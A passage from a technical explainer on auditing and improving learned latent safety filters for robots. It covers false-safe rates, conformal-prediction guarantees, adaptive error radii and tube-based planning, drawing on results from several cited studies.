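| False safes, share of all states | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| False unsafes, share of all states | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Safe starts kept safe | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

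The F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, gives both kinds of error equal weight. If the latent filter's two error rates were swapped, its F1 score would still be 0.984, but it would have seven times as many false safes. An audit should therefore report false safes separately, preferably as a share of the doomed states. About a quarter of the car's states are doomed, based on the geometry of the turning circle, so the latent filter missed roughly 1% of them and the other critic about 4%.

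The last row of the table instead measures how often the car crashed when it could have stayed safe, because all 250 starts were truly safe. It therefore can't show whether the filter values a doomed state as safe. The difference between ten failures and four is small enough that it could be chance.

These results show that a latent safety value can be accurate, but the car is an easy case. The image and heading reveal its whole state, the car has only three actions, and 2,000 random drives cover most of the square. The simulator supplies perfect failure labels, and a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about 15 steps. A robot arm handling blocks has none of these advantages, and the standard latent filter of Seo and colleagues failed in 30% of attempts at that task.

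Even another car task can be much harder. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* tested a car with two obstacles and counted the time steps it spent in a failure state. Without a filter, the average was 8.18 per episode. With the six filters that read the critic directly and kept their image encoders frozen, the average ranged from 4.66 to 9.80, and four of them did worse than no filter. An audit should therefore include runs without the filter.

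### Counting real failures

Without an exact value, the engineer can hand control to the safety policy in states that the filter would allow, and count how often the robot fails:

1. Choose random starting states valued above the filter's threshold. Take an additional sample from a narrow band just above the threshold, where a small error is enough to make a doomed state pass.
2. Run the safety policy on the robot or in a conventional simulator for longer than the slowest known failure.
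3. Judge each run by its true outcome, not by the margin network's output.
4. Report the failures in the two samples separately, along with the number of runs.

On a physical robot, a simple way to reach the band is to run the task policy until the value has fallen almost to the threshold, then switch to the safety policy. The filter would take over at about the same point.

Imagined rollouts cannot replace real ones. For example, a car that starts its turn 1.00 m from the obstacle's centre clears the obstacle in a rollout imagined with the faulty turning rate, but hits it in reality.

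A failed run does not prove that the starting state was unsafe, since a better policy might have kept the robot safe. The filter has still failed, because it relies on this safety policy. A successful run from a state valued below zero is stronger evidence, because it shows that the state was probably wrongly classified as unsafe. A few runs from states valued just below zero therefore show how cautious the filter is.

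Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, turn the count into a guarantee. Suppose k of N independent runs fail. For a small chosen probability β of drawing a misleading sample, find an ε that satisfies

sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

Here ε is a share of states, not the one-step error, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. With confidence 1−β, at most a share ε of the states in the sampled set is doomed. For 95% confidence, the smallest such ε is:

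| Failures | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Even if a hundred runs on a robot all succeed, 3% of the accepted states could still be doomed. The guarantee applies only to the distribution the engineer drew the starting states from. A task policy that often steers towards danger could encounter doomed states much more frequently.

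### Raising the threshold from the results

The same runs can correct the value without retraining. For the car with the faulty turning rate, the highest learned value of any doomed state is about +0.06, which occurs 1.02 m from the obstacle's centre with the car heading straight at it. A threshold of 0.06 would remove every false safe caused by this fault, but the filter would also intervene whenever the car came within about 6 cm of the obstacle.

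*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) searches for such a threshold by sampling. It expands the learned unsafe set until no sampled run from the remaining states fails. In a test on a simulated car, the expanded set covered all the truly unsafe states. However, a single state with a badly overestimated value can raise the threshold everywhere.

Lin and Bansal's later method tolerates some failures and weakens the guarantee accordingly. They tested it on three cars avoiding one another, a problem with nine state variables. Lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified safe set from 0.56 to 0.81. Their confidence requirement was extreme (β = 10⁻¹⁶), so certifying even 99% safety would take almost 3,700 runs without a failure, which is realistic only in a simulator.

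*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) lets the user choose an acceptable share of unsafe states and a confidence level, then computes how far to raise the threshold. *From Global to Local* (2026) makes each run cover more states by bounding how far trajectories from nearby starting points can deviate from the tested one. This bound gives a lower limit on the value throughout the neighbourhood.

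These methods evaluate the value together with its policy, so the source of the errors doesn't matter. They are therefore suitable for values learned in imagination, provided the runs take place outside the world model.

### Retraining to see whether the boundary moves

Another check is to train several critics and compare where their values change sign. An engineer might keep the encoder, world model and margin network fixed and train critics with imagination horizons of 10, 25 and 40 steps, using three random seeds for each. All nine critics then evaluate the same held-out frames, including those leading up to recorded failures.

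If the sign of the value changes between seeds at the same horizon, the critic's training is unstable or some states lack training data. If it changes consistently with the horizon, likely causes are drift in the later imagined states or missing updates where the rollouts end. Frames where the critics disagree are good starting points for real runs.

Agreement between the critics is weaker evidence, because with the faulty turning rate, critics with all three horizons would converge to the same wrong boundary. Also retraining the world model, with new seeds and different subsets of the recordings, tests more of the system. But if all the recordings came from a dry floor, none of the retrained models would predict how the car moves on a slippery one.

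### Reading the value or predicting ahead

A filter can read the critic's Q(z, a) for the proposed action directly instead of predicting the next latent state and computing its value. This requires no new prediction, but the critic must have learned the effects of the task policy's actions. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* compared the two methods in 50 episodes per filter.

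In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Without a filter, the robot spent an average of 4.98 steps per episode in contact. The table shows the results for two frozen image encoders:

| Encoder | Reading the critic | Predicting one step |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| R3M | 1.88 | 8.14 |

The world model predicted future images well with DINO but poorly with R3M. With R3M, adding the prediction made the filter worse than no filter. Across six encoders and three tasks, one-step prediction had fewer violations than direct reading in ten of the 18 comparisons and more in eight, so neither method was reliably better.

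Fine-tuning the encoder while training the critic helped more consistently. With DINO-CLS, an encoder that summarises the image in one vector, violations fell from 1.28 to 0.42 in the apple task and from 4.96 to 0.60 in the car task. However, fine-tuning changes the encoder's latent space, and the old world model doesn't work with the new one.

The same study found that a margin network can classify failures well without producing a good filter. Some of the best failure classifiers used DINO, but filters that used it never had the fewest violations. Checking the margin network therefore doesn't replace testing the value and its policy.

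A filter could also predict many steps ahead from the latest observation. Mao (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, found that predictors built around a world model outperformed direct safety predictors on long-horizon tasks. The rollout starts from the robot's current situation and does not depend on a stored value for every later step. It still accumulates drift, and if it uses the same world model as the critic, it also repeats that model's systematic errors.

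### Lowering the value when predictions go wrong

Cao and Bansal keep the learned value and one-step prediction but adjust the result according to recent prediction errors. At each step, their filter does the following:

1. Encode the new observation and measure the distance ‖z − ẑ‖ between the inferred latent and the one predicted a step earlier.
2. Add this distance to a record of recent errors and choose a radius from that record.
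3. Predict the next latent under the task policy's action.
4. Search for the lowest learned value within the radius around that prediction.
5. Use the safety policy if the lowest value is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of +0.30, and the value falls by 0.4 per unit of latent distance in the worst direction. A radius of 0.1 lowers the value to +0.26, while a radius of 0.5 lowers it to +0.10. With the threshold of 0.15 that Cao and Bansal used in simulation, only the larger radius triggers an intervention.

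The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference. Ordinary conformal prediction uses held-out errors to find a limit that a new error will exceed with at most a chosen probability. It assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive errors on a robot rarely satisfy this, so the adaptive version keeps correcting the limit:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ (α − miss(t))

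The target α is the share of errors that may exceed the radius. The term miss(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and the next radius is approximately the (1 − α(t+1)) quantile of the recorded errors. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. A miss then lowers α(t) by 0.04, which enlarges the radius, and a step without a miss raises α(t) by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius.

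After five misses in a row, α(t) falls from 0.2 to zero and the formula gives an infinite radius, so the radius needs a cap. For the simulated arm, Cao and Bansal took the 90th percentile of the errors within each of 100 calibration trajectories, then the 95th percentile of those values, which gave a cap of 2.0. The radius starts at this cap, so the filter is most cautious when it has little data.

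### Tests with a car and two robot arms

In the slippery-zone test, the measured error rose as the car entered the zone, so the radius grew, the adjusted value fell and the filter steered the car away in time. The car crashed when it used any of the three other filters. The test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure a failure rate.

In a larger comparison, Cao and Bansal simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, of which 1,286 were failures. They tested the filters under normal conditions, with the world model's time step halved or doubled, and with its observations delayed by up to four steps.

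Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. With the disturbances, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the standard latent filter. The uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues failed even less often, but it left many attempts unfinished because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled the arm. The choice between the two therefore depends on how bad an unfinished task is compared with a broken vase.

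The hardware test used a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 trajectories that would fail and 20 that would succeed with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs:

- **Normal throws.** All four filters rescued a substantial number of the failing trajectories.
- **Sudden, forceful throws.** The standard filter and ACoFi, which adapts its threshold, prevented few failures. The adaptive-radius and uncertainty-aware filters rescued many.
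- **Observations ten steps late.** The best of the other filters rescued half as many trajectories as the adaptive-radius filter.

At 15 steps per second, that last delay is two-thirds of a second. The old images looked ordinary, which may explain why the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. Each result comes from only 20 replays, so small differences mean little. The replayed actions also could not change after an intervention, which probably hid the stalling seen in simulation.

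The search for the lowest value took the total computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available.

Other evidence supports checking predictions against observations. In a driving simulator, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* found that a planner avoided no obstacles when it relied on its world model, but avoided all 28 when it received their true coordinates. Ensemble disagreement was no better than chance at identifying obstacles, which fits the results of *Biased Dreams*.

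### When a wrong value agrees with itself

ACoFi, short for Adaptive Conformal Filtering, also learns from errors during operation, but it measures them in the value. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the critic's estimate with the target computed after the next observation:

score = max{ Q(z, a) − target, 0 }

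The target is the same discounted target used to train the critic, but computed with the latent inferred from the real next image. A positive score means that the critic's estimate was higher than this target, which also depends on the critic. The same adaptive rule converts past scores into a safety allowance, which raises the threshold for the next action.

They tested ACoFi on a simulated car under the training conditions and with random changes to its speed and steering. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the learned value was at or below the threshold:

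| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

ACoFi did better than the fixed threshold in every condition. However, violations were identified using the learned value, not collisions, so an unsafe state that was wrongly classified as safe would not be counted. ACoFi's guarantee has the same limitation because it bounds the long-run share of task actions that lead to a learned value below the threshold, whatever the true value is.

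The car with the faulty turning rate shows how such a check can fail. Suppose the car is 1.05 m from the obstacle's centre and driving straight at it. One step later it is at 1.00 m, as predicted. The critic gives that position a value of +0.04, so its estimate matches the target and the score is about zero, but the true value is −0.02. The observed position is correct, but both the estimate and the target are based on the assumption that the car can still turn away.

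### What the one-step correction leaves unrepaired

Measuring latent prediction error would not expose this fault in time either. The faulty model predicts straight driving perfectly, so the error stays near zero until the car begins to turn, when it may already be too late. The radius would help only if it were still near its initial cap or if large errors had been recorded during earlier turns.

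Cao and Bansal's method reacts to current one-step errors, but it does not retrain the critic or correct a value that long rollouts have distorted. If the learned value is wrongly positive throughout the search radius, the lowest value found is still positive. The search can also include latent states that no real observation would produce, and these may trigger unnecessary interventions.

The guarantee covers how often errors exceed the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such steps in a run of T steps is at most

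α + α_traj + (max{α, 1−α} + λ) / (Tλ)

Here α_traj is the tolerance within calibration trajectories and α_cal is the tolerance across them, and both are used to set the cap. For the simulated arm they were 0.1 and 0.05, so the bound for a run of 100 steps (10 seconds) is 47%, with 95% probability. For the real arm both were 0.25, and the bound over 10 seconds is about 56%, with 75% probability.

Even a much lower rate would not guarantee safety, because the misses could all occur in the second before a collision. The result also requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. Cao and Bansal note that this can fail if the calibration data contain no recovery actions, the actions the filter takes when it intervenes. They describe their method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantee.

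### Error sets over a whole plan

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, account for errors that accumulate over several future steps. Their system is a planner rather than a filter, and chooses a whole sequence of actions inside a latent world model. They measure one-step errors on held-out transitions and use conformal prediction to put an ellipsoid around each predicted state. The planner carries these error sets forward, along with the robot's future feedback corrections, to form a tube around the planned trajectory. It accepts only plans whose whole tube stays out of the learned failure region and within familiar latent states.

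A 10% limit on the chance of leaving the tube over 20 steps allows each step to contribute at most 0.5%. Calibrating at that level takes at least 199 held-out transitions. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite error set. The guarantee assumes that the errors on the robot are exchangeable with the calibration errors and that deviations from the plan follow a linear approximation of the model. It covers only the latent trajectory, so the planner needs a separately calibrated classifier to recognise failures.

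Nath and colleagues tested three simulated tasks: keeping an arm's joint within a range of angles, moving a cube without lifting the gripper above 9 cm, and moving a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed safe:

| Method | Joint | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without safety constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Same planner with a latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
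| Planner with constraints but no tube | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Planner with constraints and tube | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence that allowing for prediction error matters, since the same kind of planner became much safer on the cube and rope tasks when it did so. The filter's poor results are harder to interpret. Nath and colleagues say that its value failed to separate safe from unsafe states in the rope task, but they do not establish whether the margin network, the critic or drift was responsible. They tested the filter and their full method from 35 starting conditions per task. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for a filter that must make 15 decisions a second.

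A latent filter could instead include an error set in the safety backup during training. With r as the radius of the one-step error set, the backup would become

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of [ lowest V within r of ẑ′ ] }

Each backup would then allow for another prediction error, so the value would cover errors along the whole trajectory. None of the latent filters described above trains its critic this way. The likely obstacle is excessive caution. If the dynamics neither amplify nor shrink errors, the allowances in the discounted form could together lower a value by as much as 0.99 with a radius of 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With margins between −1 and 1, few states might then be classified as safe unless the one-step error were much smaller or the dynamics damped it.
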